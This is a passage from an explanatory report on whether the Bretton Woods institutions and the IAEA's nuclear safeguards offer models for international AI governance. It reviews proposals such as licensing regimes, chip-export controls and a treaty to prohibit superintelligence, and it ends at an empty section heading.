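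Vague wording made ratification easier. Members could keep their currency controls during a transition period with no firm end. Keynes described the plan in London as the opposite of the gold standard, while White, in Washington, called it consistent with a modern version of one. Senator Robert Taft, who said that lending to unstable countries meant pouring money "down a rat hole", read Keynes's words into the record to embarrass the administration.

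The United States had its own reasons to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision* notes that American firms and farmers wanted to sell abroad after the war. The Treasury sent speakers across the country to present the plan as a defence against future dictators and a third world war. Mikesell, one of the speakers, later described the speeches as full of unrealistic promises. Most of the leading New York banks opposed the IMF, but Congress approved membership in July 1945. The IMF was established that December with 29 members.

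### What failed

The Soviet Union was not among them, although its delegates had signed the conference's final act after winning concessions, including a larger IMF quota than the Americans had first offered. Members had to report the size of their gold reserves, which the Soviet delegates treated as a military secret. As far as Mikesell knew, the Soviet government never gave its reasons for staying out. He believed it was turning away from capitalist countries in general and feared that officials who worked with them would become disloyal.

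Under the American loan, Britain had a year to start letting foreigners convert the pounds they earned into dollars. It did so on 15 July 1947, but holders of pounds bought dollars so quickly that the government suspended convertibility on 20 August, with most of the loan gone. The United States had insisted on the rule before Britain's economy could bear it. From 1948 the much larger Marshall Plan paid for Europe's recovery, and Mikesell judges that the IMF was largely irrelevant for its first 15 years. The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958.

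Governments also planned an International Trade Organization alongside the IMF and the Bank. In 1948, at a conference in Havana, 53 countries signed a charter that covered tariffs, employment, investment, commodity prices and business cartels. Many American companies disliked it, some because it restricted trade too much and others because it had too many exceptions. President Truman gave up asking Congress for approval in 1950, and the organisation was never created.

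A smaller agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), took its place. In 1947, while the charter was still under negotiation, 23 countries had exchanged tariff cuts under the GATT. They applied it provisionally from 1948 and could keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of it. Truman could accept it under powers he already had, without a new vote in Congress. A member that lowered a tariff for one country had to lower it for all members, so every member benefited from each round of talks. The GATT lasted until the World Trade Organization succeeded it in 1995 (Greenspon, 2020, *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*).

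The pegs failed because of the dollar's double role. Other countries wanted more dollars as reserves as their trade grew, and they got them when the United States spent more abroad than it earned. American gold reserves did not keep pace, and by the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the United States could redeem at $35 an ounce. Each government therefore had reason to ask for gold before the others did. The United States could have raised the official gold price, but that required an act of Congress and would have penalised countries that had held dollars instead of gold. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon ended the conversion of dollars into gold without first consulting the IMF. Governments tried new pegs that December, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

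The IMF outlasted the rules it was founded to supervise. It shifted towards lending to countries in crisis, especially poorer ones, and now has 191 members.

### What could carry over to AI

The division of labour between institutions is probably the easiest feature of Bretton Woods to copy. White's first draft gave his two institutions powers over tariffs, export subsidies and raw materials, and even included a charter of human rights. Other US departments objected and he dropped most of this, so the institutions' narrower scope owed as much to rivalry in Washington as to good design. But when the trade organisation failed, the IMF and the Bank carried on. An AI regime could likewise separate safety standards from funding, so that a dispute over money would not stop inspections. The GATT's history also suggests that a few governments can start with commitments they are ready to accept and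 add to them later.

An AI regime might offer states funding and access to compute or models in return for accepting safety rules. But such offers work mainly on countries that need what the institution has. The IMF could refuse a loan to a borrower, but it had little influence over a country with a balance-of-payments surplus, and the United States had rejected Keynes's proposal to charge countries for running surpluses. The United States and China are in a similar position in AI. They have their own developers and would gain little from a shared fund, so a regime would need some other way to influence them.

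A lead state can also make a regime more acceptable by following the rules it asks of others. For more than two decades the United States converted foreign governments' dollars into gold at a fixed price, which limited its freedom and gave others a reason to trust the system. It stopped when the cost became too high, and no one could prevent it. The comparable commitment for AI would be to let outsiders examine American models on the same terms as foreign ones. Other governments would have to consider what would happen if a later president withdrew that commitment.

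AI lacks some important conditions that Bretton Woods had. Greenspon points out that governments ran the monetary system, while private companies with staff and investors in many countries play a major part in AI. A finance minister could commit a central bank directly, but a government would need legal powers over OpenAI or DeepSeek, and would have to use them, to commit either company. Greenspon also describes barriers to entry as high in the monetary system and relatively low in AI. That was a fair description of AI in general in 2020, but it fits frontier AI less well because only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

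Breaches of the Bretton Woods rules were also easier to see. Traders and governments could check exchange rates every day, so a country could hardly hide a devaluation. An AI developer can keep a dangerous model on its own servers, and even the developer's own tests may not reveal what the model can do. Mistakes were also easier to repair under Bretton Woods, because the IMF could lend to a country that had run out of dollars. Nobody can recall a stolen model or an open-weight one that people have copied.

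The Soviet Union's absence did limited damage to the monetary system because the country had a planned economy and traded relatively little with the West. China's absence from an AI regime would be more serious, because Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and people in member states could download them regardless of what their governments had agreed.

The Bretton Woods Committee's *Rebuilding International Cooperation* (2026) recommends that smaller coalitions of like-minded countries begin work on AI and other shared risks, as an interim step towards wider cooperation. It does not propose repeating 1944, and the committee, which supports the postwar institutions, says the old system never found workable answers on trade imbalances, industrial subsidies or inequality. Smaller coalitions suit present politics better than a conference of all states would, but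 a coalition without the United States would lack the gold and credit that made the 1944 agreement worth joining.

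## How does the IAEA inspect, and how well has it worked?

Exchange rates were public, so the IMF did not need inspectors to detect a devaluation. Nuclear material is much easier to hide, and after 1945 governments disagreed about whether inspectors could keep track of it. The IAEA's present system grew out of two more ambitious plans that failed early in the Cold War.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

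In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. Two months later a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan. The committee concluded that inspectors could not provide enough security while national governments ran their own nuclear industries. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could produce bomb material and to inspect the rest, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and then worked at the agency for more than two decades.

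Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a tougher version in June 1946. Under it, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never put into effect. A friendlier offer might also have failed. Fischer describes three earlier occasions when scientists or officials urged Washington to seek an understanding about the bomb, and he doubts that Stalin would have responded.

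President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would hand over uranium and other bomb material to a new agency, which would store it and allocate it for peaceful uses. He said governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, the main purpose was to shrink the American and Soviet stockpiles until neither side had enough for a knock-out blow. But the United States pledged only 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, and the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 under Eisenhower.

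When the Statute came into force in July 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to start soon. Washington soon weakened the agency further by supplying other countries with nuclear fuel directly. In Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, the economist Tyler Cowen quotes Fischer's explanation that the agency had no effective safeguards system yet and that American officials preferred to choose their own partners.

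Inspection became the agency's best-known job because more countries were learning to build nuclear bombs. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964. Governments approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

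Almost every country has joined the NPT, and the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But inspection terms are unequal. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they let inspectors check only particular facilities and supplies. The NPT also left nuclear industries under national control, an arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal had thought inspectors could not make safe.

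### One plant, from declaration to Security Council

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can separate it out. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons builds a plant that turns separated plutonium into reactor fuel.

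A state must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a plant that will handle plutonium. The state describes the layout, the equipment and the route the plutonium will take, and inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings. Once the plant is running, the operator regularly lists every batch of material. This inventory gives the material's type, quantity, form and location, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

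Inspectors then check the books much as an auditor would check a warehouse. They calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant began the year with 300 kg of plutonium, received 120 kg, shipped 110 kg and has 309.4 kg at the end, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in pipes, and measurements are imprecise, so the inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than normal errors would explain. This method works less well at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

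Seals and cameras help to cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and cameras record movements. During an inspection, staff count items, measure their radiation and take samples for laboratories. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a dishonest operator might conceal missing material, including falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting several plants at the same time.

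In Vienna, analysts combine the state's declarations and the inspectors' measurements with sources such as trade data, scientific papers and news reports. Krawec considers this cross-checking the main reason the system works. About once a year, the analysts draw a conclusion about each state. For some countries, they can conclude only that the declared material has stayed in peaceful use. For others, which have given the agency wider access, they may conclude that all the country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

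If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the director general takes the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it has considerable freedom over when to do so, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. The agency can suspend assistance and the privileges of membership, but sanctions that bind every country need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto.

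### How much material, and how fast?

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so they concentrate on amounts large enough for a weapon. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium the IAEA uses 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The time available to detect a diversion should roughly match this conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The traditional goals are as follows.

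| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already in metal form | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
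| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The weights for uranium refer to the uranium-235 in it, not to the whole stock. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that contains

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

and 265 divided by 25 gives about 10.6 significant quantities. This is where the frequent statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons comes from. Iran would still have had to enrich the uranium further to reach the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer.

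Stored plutonium oxide therefore needs monthly checks, while fresh fuel for an ordinary power station may need only one a year. The conversion times assume that a state has already built and tested everything else a bomb requires, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, a monthly visit would be too late if the material was already metal and the state was ready to use it within ten days. Cameras and more frequent visits reduce that risk. Where the agency is confident that a state has no secret activities, it accepts longer detection times.

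### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Safeguards can fail because inspectors do not know about a weapons programme, because a state refuses to let them in, or because governments do not stop a programme after inspectors report evidence of it. In Iraq in the 1980s, the main failure was that inspectors did not detect the programme.

Iraq belonged to the NPT and passed its regular inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers there, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme that had run for several years, perhaps a decade. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They had gone only to the buildings that held declared material, so they had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but not whether it was complete.

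After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and turn it into a bomb before the agency could react. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Ordinary inspections would probably have revealed the missing fuel, though perhaps not in time.

The IAEA spent the next few years working out how to look for undeclared activities, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary. According to an undated IAEA leaflet, 136 states have an additional protocol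 in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance when all was well and to give it a larger role after something had gone wrong. After Chernobyl, for example, they strengthened its work on reactor safety.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear weapons outside the NPT, so inspectors had no right to search the country for them. It dismantled the bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in 1993. The inspectors then had to establish that no material was missing. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had produced, and compared this with the remaining stock. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.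 This is one of the agency's best results, but South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted the inspectors to confirm it.

North Korea had made no such decision. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow safeguards inspections until 1992, when it declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it on one occasion. Laboratory tests on the inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the separation. American satellite photographs had helped to identify the sites.

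Inspectors had detected the discrepancy within months, but they could not get into the two sites. North Korea announced it would leave the NPT, which allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and then suspended the decision. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States slowed the nuclear programme by freezing plutonium production from 1994 until the agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Cowen says it "simply left the agency", which is correct but omits the early detection, which gave governments more than a decade's warning before the test.

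### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA had not known that the building might be a reactor, and received American intelligence about it only in April 2008. Syria, which had no Additional Protocol, let inspectors visit once, that June, after it had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused further access to the site. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with Russia and China against, to report the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

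All three kinds of failure therefore occurred in Syria. The intelligence agencies that found the reactor kept the information to themselves for months, so IAEA inspectors never saw the building intact. In June 2025 the government that replaced President Assad's agreed to give the IAEA access again.

The Security Council also divided over Syria's chemical weapons, which come under another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can demand a challenge inspection at very short notice, according to Wasil (2024) in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Stricter measures needed the Council's approval, and Russia, Syria's ally, blocked them, which stronger inspection powers could not have prevented.

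### Iran, from 2002 to December 2026

The IAEA also needed outside help to discover Iran's secret enrichment programme. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then investigated for several years, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed a series of sanctions that helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough material for a bomb if it broke the deal.

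For a while, detection, access and response all worked. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Nevertheless, President Trump withdrew in 2018 because he thought the deal gave Iran too much and required too little inspection. He restored American sanctions, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits and cut back the inspectors' access. Wasil's main lesson is that such an agreement depends on the political leaders of the major powers, however good its inspectors are.

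The latest dispute began when inspectors found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found it in non-compliance. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined in. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The earlier date is correct, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The finding therefore concerned Iran's older secrecy, and the bombing created a second problem over access.

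That second problem is access. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed enrichment plants. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the 440.9 kg survives, although the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is at one site. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attacks prevented the inspection due the next day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

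Iran's ambassador to the agency says safe access to the damaged sites is "materially impossible". According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends. Iran has an obvious reason to fear that a precise list of surviving material would help the next attacker. But keeping that information secret also makes it impossible to rule out that Iran is preparing a bomb.

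The Board deferred the step three times before voting on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto sanctions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Earlier Council sanctions, suspended under the 2015 deal, had already returned in 2025. Iran also rejects the Council's remaining role under that deal. In a letter of 2 December 2026, it argued that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired and that the IAEA had no legal basis for further reports under it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

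In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though this does not mean it found a diversion. It asked for "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

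In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that better facts would not have prevented the war. Hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, he says, but the bombing went ahead anyway. He concedes that some facts remained in dispute, above all whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium far more easily than they can establish a government's intentions.

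### Has the model already failed?

Some critics think this record rules out the IAEA as a model for AI. In a 2023 commentary on OpenAI's proposal for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Watson argued that the model had already failed. He wrote that if AI is as dangerous as its critics fear and governments rely on an agency like the IAEA, "we're already doomed". The cases give him a good deal of support. The IAEA missed Iraq's programme, Syria's reactor and Iran's first enrichment plant, and North Korea built a bomb even though inspectors had caught it early. This record would not be good enough if a single undetected AI system could cause a catastrophe.

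Cowen opens his assessment with Fischer's remark that the agency was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years. Fischer was writing about the American and Soviet arsenals, which Eisenhower had hoped to shrink by having the agency collect bomb material. The two governments never gave it enough material to do this, and the NPT later exempted their weapons from inspection. The remark is therefore weak evidence on whether safeguards discouraged other countries from building a first bomb. It does matter for AI, because the leading powers' systems are the ones that most need checking.

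Supporters can point out that nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The nine are the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Of these, only North Korea had ever promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors had no authority over the weapons programmes of the other eight, so the safeguards system can hardly be blamed for not stopping them.

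But the gap between 25 and nine does not measure the IAEA's success, because Kennedy was giving a warning, and many of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on the United States to defend them. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work in the 1970s, and exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Countries that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to join the NPT, so a low rate of cheating among members partly reflects who joined. Fischer himself thought each country's decision depended more on its security needs than on export controls.

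The same comparison could also understate what the agency achieved. Historians have no case to count when a government gives up the idea of a bomb because inspectors would probably notice. Inspections can also reassure neighbours who might otherwise start their own programmes. Cowen doubts that the agency could have done much without American pressure, but he sees some value in a common framework for cooperative countries.

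Iraq offers more direct evidence of what safeguards can do. It already had highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, but for years it left that fuel alone and built secret plants to produce its own. The fuel would have been enough for only one or two bombs, so Iraq would have wanted its own supply in any case. Still, inspections made it risky to divert the fuel, which was the quickest route to a bomb, and Iraq tried this only during the crisis of 1990, when it expected a war.

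## What would an international safety agency for AI do?

Nobody can measure a dangerous ability in an AI model the way IAEA inspectors weigh plutonium, so an agency for AI would have to check something else, such as computing power, test results or a country's laws. Its designers must also decide whose conduct the rules cover, who does the checking and what happens after a breach. Most of the detailed designs date from 2023 to 2025, and they differ most in how much power they would give an international body over a company.

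### Seven kinds of institution

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models by function.

| Model | Existing example | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN's climate science panel | A panel of experts, which the UN now has |
| Building political consensus | The G7 and G20 | A forum that agrees on voluntary norms |
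| Coordinating regulation | The UN's agencies for aviation and shipping | A body that aligns national laws |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | The IAEA's safeguards department | Inspections, licences or bans |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | The Financial Stability Board | Early warning and crisis management |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A shared laboratory |
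| Distributing benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Access to models for poorer countries |

A safety agency would mainly coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions or do both. A coordinating body tells governments what their laws should require and helps them comply. An enforcing body can itself look for forbidden activity and start the process of imposing penalties. The IAEA does some of each, and Maas and Villalobos list it under both models.

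Some enforcement proposals are extreme. Turchin and colleagues imagined a UN-backed agency "functionally equivalent to a world government" for containing AI. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, wanted a narrower agency that would police weapons that lack meaningful human control and systems that nobody could contain. More recent designs mostly fall between these two.

### Common standards

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards and help governments implement them. It might also monitor compliance. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could audit national regulators, much as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks countries' measures against money laundering. Or inspectors could look for large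 data centres and enter them, which would be closest to what the IAEA does. Ho and colleagues do not choose among these methods, but they warn that governments will find it harder to agree on intrusive ones.

Under the proposal, the organisation would concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. The proposal doesn't define which ones do, and governments would find it hard to decide. Standards bodies tend to work slowly, so a small group of countries might have to deal with urgent risks first. Members could refuse to share AI technology or chips with countries that stayed out, or refuse to import their AI.

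Several of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which had an interest in facing one set of rules instead of dozens. Harmonising regulation is one of the two purposes the paper gives the organisation. Common rules would also benefit buyers and small regulators. The paper is best read as a list of options, since it leaves the difficult choices to governments.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

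In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out one of those options in much more detail. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify each country's regulation, an approach called jurisdictional certification, and leave individual companies and models to the national regulator. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the agreed rules and show that it can enforce them. The paper sketches a system of three licences.

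- A developer would need a licence for any model above a certain amount of training compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. It would tell the regulator in advance about its data, methods and hardware, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
- A company that trains models with large amounts of compute would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
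- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. It could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The two figures fit together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach the model threshold in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A developer might try to avoid attention by splitting the work among several smaller centres, which the authors foresee. They suggest that reports from data centres would help regulators notice.

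The sanction is loss of trade. Member countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, as well as other goods made with uncertified AI. They could also stop selling chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the scheme, a country must write these bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others, but these laws would make the punishment automatic unless a government acted to stop it. If a few large markets left the scheme, others might drop their bans too.

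Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims but those on trade and finance do better. This gives some support to a scheme with trade penalties. But a safety treaty may not offer each member the early gain that a trade treaty usually does. The ban on goods would also be hard to apply, because customs officers cannot see whether a car's designers used an uncertified model and would have to rely on manufacturers' records. Companies that sell certified timber keep similar records, but a company could much more easily omit its use of a chatbot than a shipment of timber.

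Certification has a clear advantage for countries with leading developers, because their own regulators would examine the companies and no international staff would see trade secrets. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which has such secrets to protect. Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them instead of each hiring a team of experts. The scheme leaves out AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services, so a defence ministry could train a model more dangerous than any company's without affecting its country's certificate.

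### Inspectors and a hold on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would resemble the IAEA more closely. It would set standards, monitor compliance, promote access to AI and eventually inspect companies and data centres itself. Belfield sees the difference from the IAIO as one of degree.

He expected the agency to develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share data and agree on methods. Governments would turn those methods into common standards at the AI summits. The agency would begin with light monitoring, such as checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Auditors would visit data centres only later, perhaps to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. The institutes have done much of the early work, but the plan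 then relied on the summits, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general statement at the 2025 Paris summit.

Belfield's rules would apply to models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a threshold he expected to rise. He thought they would affect only five to ten large companies.

Penalties would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty forbids members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states without IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A register of these chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would check whether the chips were where their owners said they were. The agreement would affect almost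 no other electronics, since he estimates that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

Belfield argues that a country cut off from new chips would soon fall behind, because each generation goes out of date within a few years. This would worry a government that wants to stay at the frontier much more than one that already had enough chips to train a dangerous model and did not need a better one. He also accepts that export controls encourage smuggling and give countries a reason to build their own chip industry, though he judged in 2024 that neither had got far.

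Stewart, a critic quoted by Maas and Villalobos, doubts that anyone can safeguard AI the way the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. He thinks the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country has adequate rules for protecting its nuclear facilities, are a better model. An AI agency modelled on these missions would resemble the IAIO more than Belfield's inspectorate.

### Pausing a model that fails its tests

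*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty that would let developers continue unless testers found an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They would test each model above it at intervals during training, with access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used.

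If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military and state projects too. They would also apply to any international laboratory, which several other proposals would exempt. The authors think the treaty needs both the United States and China.

Everything therefore depends on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues admit are weak. They quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous biology is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. An institute might hesitate to stop a project worth billions on such evidence. Righetti wants conclusive tests, such as a controlled trial of whether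 people without training could make a weapon with the model's help.

The proposal is unclear about what happens when the evidence is mixed. In one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the next, governments must act if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Negotiators would have to choose between these standards, because for many frontier models neither the developer nor the institutes could prove their case.

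Governments would also have to decide whose judgement to accept. A national AI safety institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to accept its findings. A government would then rely on its own staff to decide whether to halt its most successful company.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some authors think that nobody should train the most powerful models for now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, believes that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Someone who considers such a catastrophe very unlikely will have little reason to accept the strict rules that follow from this belief.

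Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted those rules for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft limits compute, although they would have preferred to limit what models can do.

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP.

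Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the limit is below what developers were already using by 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using these models, since anyone can already download many of them, but the separate limit on further training would prevent large improvements to them.

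The draft also restricts research, because developers could otherwise get round the limit by finding ways to do more with less compute. It would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is probably the most intrusive part, because a researcher working out a better training method on a whiteboard is much harder to detect than a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.

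MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is harsher about breaches. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, the others could treat this as a matter of self-defence and respond with measures up to and including military force.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains an earlier draft treaty that would place a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The treaty takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new international organisation would monitor and enforce the moratorium, and governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limit.

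Kaushik and Korda, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. This criticism does not fit the compute limits well, because they leave smaller models legal. It is stronger against the restrictions on research, which do apply to ideas. Howard, also cited there, fears that central control would favour companies that are already powerful, as well as criminals willing to steal their models. A ban on all large training runs would avoid the first problem, since the leading companies would have to stop too. But it would make existing models more valuable to thieves, because nobody could legally train better ones.

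### How low should the limit be?

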